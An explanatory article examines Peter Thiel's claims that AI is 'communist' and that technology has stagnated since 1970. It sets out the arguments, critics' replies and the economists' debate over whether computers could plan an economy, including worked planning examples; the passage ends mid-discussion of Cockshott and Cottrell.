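# Peter Thiel on AI as communism and on technological stagnation: the arguments and the replies

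## Who Peter Thiel is and what he has claimed

Peter Thiel is a German-American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Since 2011 he has argued that technological progress outside computing slowed sharply around 1970. Since 2018 he has also argued that artificial intelligence (AI) favours central control. People in technology and politics still quote his slogan for this view, that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist.

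Thiel was born in Frankfurt in 1967 and spent his childhood in Ohio, southern Africa and California. He studied philosophy and law at Stanford University, where he co-founded a conservative student newspaper, the Stanford Review, and met the French theorist René Girard, whose ideas about how people imitate one another still influence him. After working briefly in law and derivatives trading, he started PayPal with Max Levchin and Luke Nosek in 1998 and ran it until eBay bought it for $1.5 billion in 2002. In 2003 he launched Palantir, which he still chairs; governments and companies use its software to search and connect their data. In August 2004 he became Facebook's first outside investor, paying $500,000 for a 10.2 per cent stake. A year later he set up Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that managed about $17 billion in 2025 and was the first institutional investor in the rocket company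 SpaceX. He was also an early investor in the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. Forbes estimated his fortune at $37.7 billion in October 2026.

His hedge fund, Clarium Capital, did much worse than his other ventures. It built its strategy on the idea that the world was running out of oil and had no easy substitute. Clarium managed more than $7 billion in early 2008 but $350 million by 2011, about two-thirds of it his own money. The fund's strategy bears on his later arguments because energy is one of the main examples in his 2011 essay on technological stagnation.

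Thiel's political influence comes from his money and his associates. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, calls him the most consequential political financier in Silicon Valley's history, citing his early support for Donald Trump and his funding of J.D. Vance's Senate campaign when Vance was a long shot. Vance is now vice president, and The Harvard Salient (2026), a conservative student magazine that interviewed Thiel, describes Thiel as a major intellectual influence on him. Former employees have also taken government posts, including Michael Kratsios, who worked at Thiel's family office and became the White House's director of science and technology policy.

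Thiel has invested in both of the technologies his slogan contrasts, cryptocurrency and AI. Founders Fund started buying bitcoin in 2012, spent around $20 million on it, and sold most of its cryptocurrency for $1.8 billion in March 2022. In 2024 it helped to lead an $85 million investment in Sentient, which builds open-source AI as a counterweight to the big technology firms. Palantir sells AI software to armies and intelligence agencies.

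He also attracts unusual attention for someone who speaks in public fairly rarely. The New Yorker's *What Is It About Peter Thiel?* describes how both admirers and critics share his talks and essays and pick them apart. Some of the attention is hostile. TheWrap's *Peter Thiel, Who Secretly Bankrolled Gawker Lawsuit, to Receive Axel Springer Award* recalls his hidden funding of the case that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker, and mentions that the Vienna Festival dropped a discussion with him after protests. According to Leipziger Zeitung's *And the 2026 Axel Springer Award goes to Peter Thiel* (2026), earlier winners of the German publisher's prize include Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as well as Shoshana Zuboff, a well-known critic of the technology industry.

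### The two claims in plain words

Thiel's older claim, the stagnation thesis, is that since about 1970 progress has been fast in computing and slow in most other technology. He calls this a contrast between bits, meaning computing and information, and atoms, meaning the physical world of energy, transport, building and medicine. He told the Harvard Salient that the meaning of the word "technology" has narrowed. In 1967 it included rockets, supersonic aircraft, new crops and new medicines as well as computers, and in 2026 most people who use it mean computers. He does not deny that phones and software have improved enormously, but he complains that the improvement stopped spreading to other fields.

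Thiel says that some technologies give individuals more control while others concentrate it in a central authority. He puts cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin in the first group and AI in the second. He uses "communist" to describe the extreme of centralisation, where one authority knows enough about everybody to run things for them.

Someone could accept Thiel's claim that aircraft and reactors stopped improving and still think that AI spreads power widely, or deny the stagnation and think that AI concentrates power. But the two claims are in tension on one point, because AI is also the technology most likely to end the stagnation. In December 2025 Thiel told The Spectator (*I've been allergic to AI for a long time*) that he disliked plenty about the AI revolution, including its concentration in bigger companies, but that a society with no other source of growth would be out of its mind to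 refuse it.

### Timeline

- October 2011: Thiel, in *The End of the Future*, an essay for the American conservative magazine National Review, sets out the stagnation thesis.
- January 2018: in a debate at Stanford with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, Thiel says that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist.
- 2020: he sets AI against cryptography in a preface to a new edition of *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg which predicted that digital technology would weaken the nation state.
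- June 2025: Douthat (2025), in *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*, a New York Times podcast, questions him on stagnation, AI and the Antichrist.
- Autumn 2025: First Things, a journal of conservative religious thought, publishes "Voyages to the End of the World", by Thiel and Sam Wolfe.
- Summer 2026: First Things publishes a second essay by Thiel and Wolfe, on the Antichrist as a regulator.
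- September 2026: Thiel collects the Axel Springer Award in Berlin, and the publisher's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, interviews him for a podcast.

### What kind of record this is

Very little of this is in print under Thiel's name alone, though the 2011 essay and the 2020 preface are. He wrote his best-known book, *Zero to One* (2014), with Blake Masters, and it grew out of notes Masters took as a student in Thiel's Stanford course on startups. Wolfe co-wrote the First Things essays. Signed text is still the best evidence of Thiel's considered views, since he had time to choose the words, but outsiders can't tell which sentences in the co-written pieces began as his.

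The epigraph of Thiel's 2011 essay, reprinted in the Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*, is a passage from the Book of Revelation about the third seal and the black horse. His interest in the end of the world was already in print when newspapers treated it as a surprise in 2025.

Most of the rest is spoken remarks. Recorded interviews are reliable evidence of what he said if the whole recording or a full transcript is public. *Apocalypse Now* is an interview of that kind, with a transcript from the Hoover Institution, the think tank that hosted it. In *MD MEETS*, Döpfner advertises his podcast conversations as unedited. The Spectator labels its interview an "edited transcript", which is less reliable. At one point in it, Thiel's remarks on language models run straight into a thought about company formation that seems to answer a different question, probably because the editors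 cut something there.

Thiel speaks from memory in interviews, so his claims, including dates and figures, need checking against other sources even when he is quoted accurately. He told the Harvard Salient, for example, that President Eisenhower promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954. The phrase came from Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In the 2011 essay, Thiel had attributed the promise to the nuclear industry, which is closer.

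Thiel's spoken remarks are easier to trust as a record of his views because he repeats himself. His history of travel speed from sailing ships to Concorde appears in the 2011 essay and returns nearly word for word in the 2026 interview, as does the story of the New York Times praising the army for building the atomic bomb so fast. Public sources are enough to show that he believes in the stagnation thesis. The slogan about communism has much thinner support. Its best-known source is Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, the university's short report of the 2018 debate, which quotes the one sentence and then explains, in the reporter's words, that AI "drives large data collection across societies". It would be a mistake to quote that explanation as Thiel's reasoning.

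In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and the next month the Washington Post reported on leaked audio of them. Leaked audio is useful because it can capture what a speaker says to a friendly audience, but other people choose the excerpts that reach the public and may leave out the speaker's qualifications. Thiel has since made much of the same argument in the signed First Things essays, which can replace the leak for most purposes.

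Headlines and summaries are the least reliable sources for what Thiel has claimed. The headline of *Peter Thiel* (Kern, 2026), an article on the Swiss news site Watson, attributes to him the claim that the Pope "works for the Chinese Communists". Lichtenberg, writing about the same quarrel that month, describes a milder position, that Pope Leo XIV's openness to AI regulation makes him an unwitting helper of centralised power. Both may be fair to something Thiel said, but only Lichtenberg's version can be argued with. *Peter Thiel* (2026), a profile in a commercial archive of executives' interviews, quotes him telling Döpfner in the September 2026 interview that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation. The archive produces its summaries with AI assistance and has staff check the quotations, but the three quoted words do not show how much of the thesis he gave up.

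Thiel's provocation is at least partly deliberate. The investor Marc Andreessen has described it as a recruiting method, dating back to the Stanford Review, in which Thiel says something striking and sees which clever people come to him. At the Berlin ceremony, presenters introduced him as the "Contrarian" who always disagrees, while protesters objected to the prize, according to Grimberg's report for the German Catholic news agency KNA, *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen* (2026). So his slogans usually open an argument, and they often make stronger claims than he defends when an interviewer presses him. The argument can still be serious. In Newsweek's *The Pessimistic Billionaire*, the historian Niall Ferguson called the 2011 essay "darkly powerful" and Thiel one of the most original thinkers in America. Ferguson later moderated the Stanford debate at which Thiel called AI communist.

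### Terms the argument relies on

Under central planning, one authority, rather than markets, decides what an economy makes and who gets it. In the Soviet Union, the standard example, a state planning office set output targets for factories and allotted them coal, steel and machines. In a market economy, when steel runs short, its price rises and thousands of firms decide separately whether they can manage with less. Communism also includes common ownership and, in practice, single-party rule.

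A cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank or government in charge of it. Many computers keep a shared ledger of who owns what, which anyone can inspect. To make a payment, an owner signs a message with a secret key, and the computers check the signature and add the payment to the ledger. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the oldest and largest cryptocurrency. In the 1990s, Thiel had hoped PayPal would do something similar by letting people escape currencies that were losing value to inflation.

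A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, one small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, a vast set of numbers that training adjusts after each prediction to make the next one a little better. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or writes code. "AI" has not always meant this. Thiel complained to the Spectator that the term meant machines far smarter than people to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, sifting large amounts of data to the investor Kai-Fu Lee a few years later, and language models only after 2022. He called AI communist in January 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT came out, when the term mostly brought to mind systems for recognising faces and sorting personal data.

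Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use, so it belongs to the world of atoms as much as the world of bits.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can record or refuse the requests and change the model at any time. The developer can't do any of this when people run their own downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

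Productivity is output compared with what went into producing it, most simply output per hour of work. But a factory that buys more machines will make more per worker without anyone having invented anything. Economists therefore also calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by more labour or capital. If output grows by 3 per cent in a year and extra workers and machines account for 2 points of that, TFP has grown by 1 per cent. TFP is the usual stand-in for technical progress, but an imperfect one, because it also includes everything economists failed to measure.

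An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown. A war that killed millions would not qualify if civilisation could recover from it. Lichtenberg reports that the Antichrist in Thiel's later First Things essays is a ruler who points to existential risks, including AI, to justify sweeping authority.

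## What Thiel means by saying AI is communist

In a debate at Stanford on 31 January 2018, Thiel said, "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing," according to the technology site CTOvision. He followed this with the better-known remark that anyone who wanted to frame it "more ideologically" could say that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. So the political labels restated his claim that crypto spreads control among many separate people while AI gives it to a few at the centre.

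The moderator, Niall Ferguson, had asked whether politics would keep dividing left from right or split another way, such as between authoritarians and democrats. According to crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, Thiel answered that technologies do not map precisely onto such divisions and that forecasting them is a "treacherous business", but that he was curious about centralisation and decentralisation.

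Hoffman reportedly largely agreed with Thiel, but called crypto "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law". His labels still treat AI as centralising, but present this favourably. A legal system is also centralised, and most people would rather live under one than without one. They accept it because the law binds officials too, so the two men's disagreement depends on whether anyone can hold the owners of a powerful AI to account.

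Hoffman made a more damaging point when Ferguson asked about authoritarian regimes. According to Stanford News, he said such regimes had learned over time to "game" technology, social media and the internet to oppress people. He was "optimistic, but not utopian" that inventive people would find ways around them. If governments could turn the internet to their own use, a technology's politics can change with its users, so a label like "communist" may not stay accurate.

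### Why nobody calls AI communist

Thiel explained this at more length in two talks in the autumn of 2019. The first was at COSM, a technology conference hosted by the writer George Gilder on 23–25 October (O'Leary, 2019, *Tech Entrepreneur Peter Thiel Says Silicon Valley Is Losing Its Touch*). According to Mind Matters' transcript, *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, he said that in 1969 people expected a few large computers owned by a few companies and governments to control everything. In 1999 they expected the internet to decentralise power, and by 2019 they had returned to the 1969 view, with Google at the centre. Since the earlier forecasts had both failed, he thought the sensible bet was a move back towards decentralisation. He thought AI pushed towards centralisation, but he didn't think centralisation was bound to win.

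He then complained that everyone accepts that crypto is vaguely libertarian, but nobody will say that AI is communist. He blamed Silicon Valley, which he thought was too fond of AI, partly because AI expressed a "left-wing centralized zeitgeist". In his *2019 Wriston Lecture*, given on 13 November at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, Thiel asked "why can't we say that AI is communist". The investor Marc Andreessen later took up the idea in an interview quoted by Future of Capitalism (2021). He described AI as a left-wing idea, with central machines deciding from the top down, and crypto as a right-wing one, with many people and programs deciding from the bottom up.

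Thiel is asking for consistency, which a critic can achieve by dropping both labels. Thiel has given reasons to doubt the one about crypto. At COSM he recalled e-gold, an early digital currency backed by gold, with servers in Iceland, Dubai and a few other places. It was decentralised in theory, but the American authorities were still able to go after the company. He added that electronic payments had given the state a more precise view of people's money after 2001, the reverse of what he had hoped for at PayPal. He did call Bitcoin "the real thing".

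By February 2023 he was less sure even of that. In an interview, *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines And Xi, The CCP* (Hewitt, 2023), he said that people in the FBI had told him they would like criminals to use crypto because it makes them easier to catch. He wondered whether crypto was "actually a version of AI", meaning a way to control payments centrally. The worry is reasonable, since Bitcoin's ledger is public and anyone who can connect an address to a name can read that person's payments.

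Thiel gave his most careful version of the slogan in the same conversation. He said that technology is in some ways neutral and always depends on how humans use it, but that a technology can still lean one way, and AI leans towards centralising and controlling. This claim is much easier to defend than the slogan itself because it allows for exceptions and leaves open how strong the lean is and whether laws or competition can offset it.

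Thiel has also given four reasons, on different occasions, for saying that AI leans this way. They rest on different assumptions, so someone could accept any one and reject the rest.

### AI could let a planner run an economy

Thiel's fullest printed version of the slogan is in his preface, dated 6 January 2020, to a new edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). He thought the book had missed one big thing, the rise of China. It had presented Hong Kong as a model of the small, free jurisdictions that would flourish in the information age, but Communist China had since crushed the city. He wrote that the conflict over the future was only just beginning, and that its two technological poles were AI and crypto. AI offered the prospect of "finally solving" the calculation problem and "could theoretically make it possible to centrally control an entire economy", while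 strong cryptography offered the prospect of a decentralised world of individuals. He concluded, "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian", but allowed that the future might lie between the two.

The calculation problem is the argument that without market prices a planner cannot work out the best use of resources. For Thiel's claim to hold, an AI would have to get the information that prices carry from other sources, work out a plan before conditions changed, and get factories and workers to follow it. It would also have to deal with products not yet invented. Economists have argued for a century about whether this is possible.

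Thiel puts this claim first only in the preface, where he qualifies it with "theoretically". He was more doubtful in conversation at the Manhattan Institute, when an audience member asked him why AI was communist. He said that "in the limit case" it might solve the problems raised by Austrian economics, the school that posed the calculation problem, and so enable communism to work, but perhaps "not so much as an economic theory" as a political one.

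Eleven days after signing the preface, Thiel faced the question directly in an interview with Peter Robinson. They spoke at the Hoover Institution, at a meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market thinkers. *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism* (Thiel and Robinson, 2020) is the transcript. Robinson read out a remark by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had called the idea of a planner with enough information a "somewhat comic fiction", and asked whether AI would overturn it. "I think it's unclear", Thiel replied, and he complained of propaganda around buzzwords. He thought China might reach perhaps half of Western living standards by copying what worked in the West. Copying doesn't require solving the calculation problem, because a planner can see from other countries' markets what is worth making.

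Thiel raised the possibility in print that computers will replace markets, but he wouldn't commit himself to it in person. "AI is communist" should therefore not be read mainly as a prediction that they will.

### AI lets the centre know people better than they know themselves

Most of Thiel's explanations are about surveillance. At COSM he said that AI was communist because it was centralised and "the computer knows more about you, than you know about yourself". At the Manhattan Institute he compared it to the eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*, which sees everything from a tower. He also said there that the main uses of AI people talked about involved collecting large amounts of data to monitor people.

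"Knowing more about you than you know about yourself" could mean two things. The first is having searchable records of what you did. A phone company can look up where someone was on a Tuesday in March, which the person has probably forgotten, and a secret police can do a great deal with such records. The second, which is harder, is predicting what people want or will choose better than they could say themselves. A planner would need this second kind of knowledge, because running an economy that serves people requires finding out what they want.

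This explains how Thiel could doubt the planning claim and still use the slogan. He told Robinson that farmers might sell cabbages in a market while face-recognition software tracked people everywhere, and that such a hybrid "might work for longer than we'd like". He also said that the Chinese leadership had learned from the fall of Soviet communism to "get rid of the Marxism without getting rid of the Leninism". Marxism here means the economic programme of common ownership and planning, and Leninism means rule by a single disciplined party that tolerates no rival. When Thiel calls AI communist, he usually means that it helps this kind of party rule.

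Boing Boing, an American culture blog, objected soon after the lecture that surveillance has nothing to do with a revolutionary party leading the way to a classless society. It also pointed out that Thiel co-founded Palantir, which supplies the American immigration authorities. The first objection is right about how people ordinarily use the word "communist". Right-wing military dictatorships also watch their citizens, so "authoritarian" would describe the danger more accurately, without suggesting that it comes only from the left. Thiel had partly answered this point by calling AI "a Leninist thing", but "Leninist" is not the word in the slogan. The Palantir objection doesn't bear on whether AI centralises power, since Thiel could be right about a tendency he profits from, but it does show that governments with no connection to communism want the same tools.

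This kind of surveillance depends on more than software. One body must hold the records or be able to demand them, and people must have no practical way to avoid the cameras and databases. Life can be different in a country that has the same software but where many companies hold the records and a court must approve searches. Hoffman's phrase about the rule of law fits here.

### AI rewards scale, so few organisations hold it

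When the slogan was new, the argument from scale was about data. crypto.news illustrated it with Google, which could use machine learning so well because it had spent years gathering searches, images and records of people's behavior. Thiel himself made the argument about companies in August 2024, on Joe Rogan's podcast. Benzinga's *Peter Thiel's Tech Prophecy* quotes him as saying, "The natural structure for an AI company looks like it's a big company." He said crypto businesses could work from Miami, but it was "extremely hard" to get AI out of the San Francisco Bay Area, where the big firms are. He asked again, as he had in 2019, whether AI is communist if crypto is libertarian, but in Benzinga's account the reason for the comparison was now the size and location of firms.

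He repeated the complaint in his December 2025 interview with The Spectator, raising worries about inequality that a trade unionist could share. He said a few companies might capture much of the return from AI, which could make growth very uneven. He also thought AI was probably more of a substitute for human labour than a complement to it, so for many people it would feel zero-sum.

A few companies will keep control of AI only if the cost of building the best systems keeps smaller firms out and cheap copies and open-weight models stay well behind. Even then, those companies would compete for customers and engineers, and a customer who disliked one could go to another, whereas a central planner has no competitors. For this to become anything like communism, the state would have to direct the firms, or one firm would have to take over the rest.

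In 2019 Thiel had used that distinction to defend large companies. When Gilder asked him at COSM about the American government's cases against Google and Facebook, Thiel mentioned that he sat on Facebook's board. He then said that Silicon Valley's best defence against the charge of being too big was that the likely alternative was worse. That alternative was Chinese companies that in effect formed one organisation under the Communist Party, "even bigger, even more centralized, and literally communist". Five years later he asked whether AI was communist because American technology companies were so dominant. Both remarks make sense if centralisation is a matter of degree, with Silicon Valley somewhat centralised and Beijing more so. But on that scale American AI is less communist than Chinese AI, and the slogan doesn't express that difference.

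The British sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026) describe a similar concentration without using Thiel's label. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, a commentary that returns to the book Thiel prefaced, they argue that AI infrastructure now goes together with concentrated private ownership and government purchasing. Communists set out to abolish private ownership, so if this description is right, "communist" is the wrong word for the arrangement, even where Thiel is right about the concentration.

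### The Chinese Communist Party loves AI and dislikes crypto

Thiel treats the Chinese Communist Party's liking for AI as outside confirmation of his claim. He made the point at Stanford, according to crypto.news, and again at COSM. At the Manhattan Institute he went further, saying that AI is "literally communist because China loves AI; it hates crypto". In the preface he called it "no coincidence" that AI was the Party's favourite technology. The reasoning is that a ruling party knows its own interests, so its preferences show what a technology is good for.

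Thiel's claim about crypto is stronger than his claim about AI. Nobody can take a person's coins without the secret key, as crypto.news points out. A government that wants to control where money goes therefore has an obvious reason to ban crypto, as China has done.

The Party's enthusiasm for AI is much weaker evidence, because it has other explanations. Governments, including democratic ones, also want AI for economic growth, for their armies and for prestige. The affinity would count as evidence only if communist governments wanted AI more than others do, and wanted it because it centralises. Thiel has not tried to show either. Communist governments were also fond of steel mills and dams, but this tells us little about their politics, since other governments were building them too.

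Thiel's own account of Chinese AI contains a counter-example. When he returned to COSM in 2022, he described two systems, according to extracts in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel’s Take on What Has Really Happened With AI*. At home, the Party imposes a centralised system based on face recognition, and "everybody knows they're being monitored". Abroad there is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which he called a weapon designed to derange Americans through "decentralized and heightened contradictions". Whether or not he is right about TikTok, he was describing an AI product that does harm by dividing people, with no central authority telling them all the same thing. On that account, the centralising comes from how the Party uses AI at home, and not necessarily from the technology.

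### What "AI" meant, and whether he still says it

The surveillance argument suited the AI of 2018, which mostly meant face recognition and data mining. Thiel knew the term was loose. At the Manhattan Institute he said it could mean the next generation of computers, the last one or anything in between, including the killer robot of the *Terminator* films. At COSM in 2022 he said the technology that had transformed Chinese surveillance was "barely AI at all", just big data. He made a similar complaint in December 2025, when he told The Spectator that a 2016 Obama administration report on AI would have read the same with "computers" in place of every "AI". He said that in the decade before language models passed the Turing test, people had forgotten that passing it was what they used to mean by AI. A machine passes the test if it can hold a written conversation well enough for a judge to take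 it for a person.

Less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Thiel told Hewitt that it was probably the biggest event in technology since the iPhone, and he repeated the slogan. He gave the same reasons as before, that AI was "a technology to centralize data, to monitor data" and that China had already had it for a decade. He did not explain why the slogan still applied to this new kind of AI.

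Parts of Thiel's case still apply to language models. Older systems could match a face or flag a word, and a language model can also read millions of private messages and summarise what each writer seems to think, which no police force ever had the staff to do. The argument from scale still holds in a different form, since language models learn mostly from text that many firms can collect, so the scarce input is now compute more than personal data. Other parts fit badly, because police forces and companies ran the face-recognition systems of 2018 and pointed cameras at citizens, whereas people choose to use chatbots for their own purposes, such as writing a contract or arguing with a landlord. Closed models, whose developers can record every request, come closer to what Thiel feared than open-weight ones do.

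He was still using the slogan in August 2024, but in the Spectator interview of December 2025 he complained about concentration without calling AI communist. His wording also changed slightly in a routine he has repeated for years, in which Europe must choose between three doors to the future. In January 2020 the second door was "the Chinese communist AI". In December 2025 it was "the totalitarian CCP surveillance state", with no mention of AI. This is thin evidence that he has given up the slogan, since the interviewers did not ask him about it and the magazine edited the transcript. But his emphasis has moved. In the 2026 quarrel over Pope Leo XIV, he warned against the centralised power of people who want to regulate AI.

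## Could AI plan an economy?

Thiel suggested in his 2020 preface that AI might solve the calculation problem, the difficulty of planning an economy without market prices. If the difficulty lies in the arithmetic, better machines and algorithms will eventually remove it, and by late 2026 they have removed a good deal of it. But computing power helps much less if nobody can collect the necessary data, or if some of it doesn't exist until people trade.

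### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the economists' debate about planning with a lecture in 1919. According to Wikipedia's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, he was answering a book in which Otto Neurath had argued that central planning was feasible. In the essay that followed, *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that if the state owns every mine, mill and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. A planner can then count tonnes of steel and hours of labour but has no common unit for adding them up. For example, a new railway would save some coal and drivers' time every year, but building it would use up steel, timber and the work of engineers who could have built something else. Prices would let the planner compare the savings with the costs, and Mises thought that without them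 the planner could only guess. His objection concerned the goods used to make other goods, since he accepted that citizens could go on trading consumer goods among themselves.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find those prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for steel, and managers of state firms would treat it as fixed and choose their cheapest production method. If managers ordered more steel than the mills made, the board would raise the price, and if steel piled up unsold, the board would lower it. Consumers would still choose what to buy, and workers would still choose their jobs. Lange thought markets also found prices by trial and error, so private owners were not essential. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he went further. He thought an electronic computer would do the job much faster than a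 market, because markets adjust with long delays, overshoot, and may never settle, as business cycles show. Thiel, an opponent of socialism, made a later version of this argument in his remark about AI.

Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises's ideas, had already raised a different objection to planning, known as the knowledge problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that if someone had all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he denied that anyone could have it. A committee of experts might collect scientific knowledge, but much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as that a machine is standing idle or that a worker has a skill nobody is using. The people on the spot know these things, and usually only they can act on them in time.

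Hayek argued that prices let such people coordinate with everyone else without knowing much about them. Users of tin economise when its price rises, and they don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

### A plan small enough to work by hand

Hayek's concession about logic became more concrete with linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when goals and limits are sums of fixed proportions. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed it in the late 1930s from practical problems in industry, and others reinvented it in the West. Here is a whole economy with two resources and two products:

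| | Steel | Labour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tractor uses | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| One plough uses | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The economy has | 100 | 80 | |

The planner wants to choose the number of tractors, T, and the number of ploughs, P, that make 5T + 4P as large as possible while keeping 2T + P to at most 100 and T + 2P to at most 80.

The planner could start by making only tractors. The steel runs out at 50 tractors, worth 250, with 30 units of labour idle. Making one fewer tractor frees 2 steel, enough for two ploughs, so the planner loses 5 in value and gains 8. The swap also uses 3 units of the idle labour, since two ploughs need 4 and the missing tractor releases 1. After ten swaps no labour is idle, and the plan is 40 tractors and 20 ploughs, worth 280. Any further change would lower its value.

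The same arithmetic gives prices for steel and labour. With one extra unit of steel, the best plan makes two-thirds of a tractor more and a third of a plough less, and its value rises by 2. With one extra unit of labour, its value rises by 1. Economists call the value added by one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. At these prices, a tractor costs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 to make and a plough costs 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which is what each is worth. A new product, such as a harrow that takes one unit of steel and one of labour, would cost 3, so the planner should make it only if it is worth more than that.

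This is a real answer to Mises because the planner has a price for steel, and can use it to decide whether harrows are worth making, even though nobody in this economy has ever bought or sold steel. Lange's board could find the same price by raising its own price for steel until orders matched the stock.

But the planner had to know eight numbers before starting: four for the recipes, two for the stocks and two for the values. If the head of the tractor works says that a tractor takes 2.5 units of steel, when it really takes 2, the calculation still runs, but it finds the best plan for the wrong numbers, which is 30 tractors and 25 ploughs, worth 250. The works receives 75 units of steel, uses 60 and keeps 15 in case of future shortages.

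Errors in the values do less damage at first. The best plan is still 40 tractors and 20 ploughs if a plough is worth anything between 2.5 and 10. Above 10, the planner should make only ploughs. But the shadow prices change even when the best plan doesn't. If a plough is worth 3 instead of 4, the price of steel rises to 2⅓ and the price of labour falls to ⅓, which affects every later decision that uses those prices.

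### How long would the arithmetic take?

For decades the usual objection to planning a whole economy was that it has far too many products to plan for. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott was already proposing AI methods for the job in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, which cites a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's population would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone.

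The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a more careful estimate in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet planners. He used the best guarantee he had for solving a linear programme with modern methods, in which the number of steps is proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε). Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of limits on them and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If n and m grow together, the number of steps grows as n^3.5, so a plan with a thousand times as many quantities needs about 30 billion times as many steps. Accepting a rougher plan reduces the number of steps very little, because ε enters the formula only through a logarithm.

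The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983, down to particular ball-bearings and sizes of shoe. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size on a desktop in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan would have 12 billion quantities and, even on that assumption, would take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years, to calculate.

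In 2026, a supercomputer would suit this calculation better than a desktop. The economist Allin Cottrell's *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (2021) gives the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2013 as about 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), something like a million times the speed of one desktop core. At that speed, Shalizi's 30 billion seconds would shrink to under nine hours. The fastest single machines now exceed 1,000 petaflops, at least five times the 2013 total, which would cut the time to under two hours.

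That figure assumes that thousands of processors can share the work perfectly, and they can't. In his follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi pointed out that large speed-ups from parallel computing need a table of constraints with a very particular structure, which an economy has no special reason to have. If the machine achieved 1 per cent of its rated speed, the plan would take about a week. A planning office could still work with that, and it is far less than the earlier estimate of a thousand years.

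The planner could easily use up this gain by asking for more detail. Because the work grows so steeply, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a plan only about seven times larger in the same time. The plan also has to list goods separately by date if they spoil or if people need them on a certain day. Shalizi considered enlarging the plan by a factor of a million instead of his thousand, which multiplies the work by 10^21. The 2026 machine at full speed would then need more than six million years.

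All such estimates also depend heavily on the method. Cottrell was replying to the economist Lucas Engelhardt, who had calculated in 2013 that sharing out 80,000 goods among 6 billion people would take those 500 supercomputers 10^19 years. Engelhardt had assumed a general technique for solving equations, whose computing time rises with the cube of the number of unknowns. Cottrell used a simpler method. His program gives everybody an equal share, moves each good from people who value an extra unit less to those who value it more, and repeats. On a desktop it needed three or four rounds and about a minute for 100 million unknowns, and he estimated that the supercomputers would solve Engelhardt's problem in about five minutes. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10^24. Cottrell didn't think the question was worth much, because it assumes that planners know every consumer's preferences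 in full. He calls this assumption "absurd" and doubts that even consumers know their own preferences in full.

Shalizi's more lasting mathematical objection is that real production doesn't come in fixed proportions. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same with ten passengers as with a hundred. With fixed costs like this, a planner has to decide whether to run a route or open a factory at all, as well as how much it should do. Two possible factories give four combinations to compare, and for the 50,000 industrial establishments that Nove counted in the Soviet Union, the number of combinations has about 15,000 digits. Solvers can skip most of them and often find a good plan, but nobody has a general method that is sure to find the best one in a reasonable time. Shalizi says markets handle fixed costs badly too, because such costs tend to lead to monopolies.

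### Adding up a plan and choosing one

Cockshott and Cottrell, who have defended planning together for decades, think the usual estimates greatly overstate the work it requires. For 10 million products, a table showing how much of each product goes into every other would have 100 trillion cells, but nearly all of them would be empty, because most products are not used to make most others. Bread, for example, contains no ball-bearings. In *Against Hayek* (2007), they allowed 2,000 inputs for each product, which they thought very high, and even then only one cell in 5,000 would hold a number.

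They show the method on an economy of iron, coal, corn and bread. Consumers want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Baking bread takes corn and coal, and mining coal takes iron and coal. The program adds these inputs to the total, then works out what is needed to make them, adds that, and repeats. Each round changes the totals by less than the one before, and after 20 rounds they settle at 3,708 tons of iron, 34,896 of coal and 1,667 of corn. For 10 million products, they estimated that the calculation would take about an hour on a single 2006 processor with 6,000 euros' worth of memory. A planning authority could rerun it every day.

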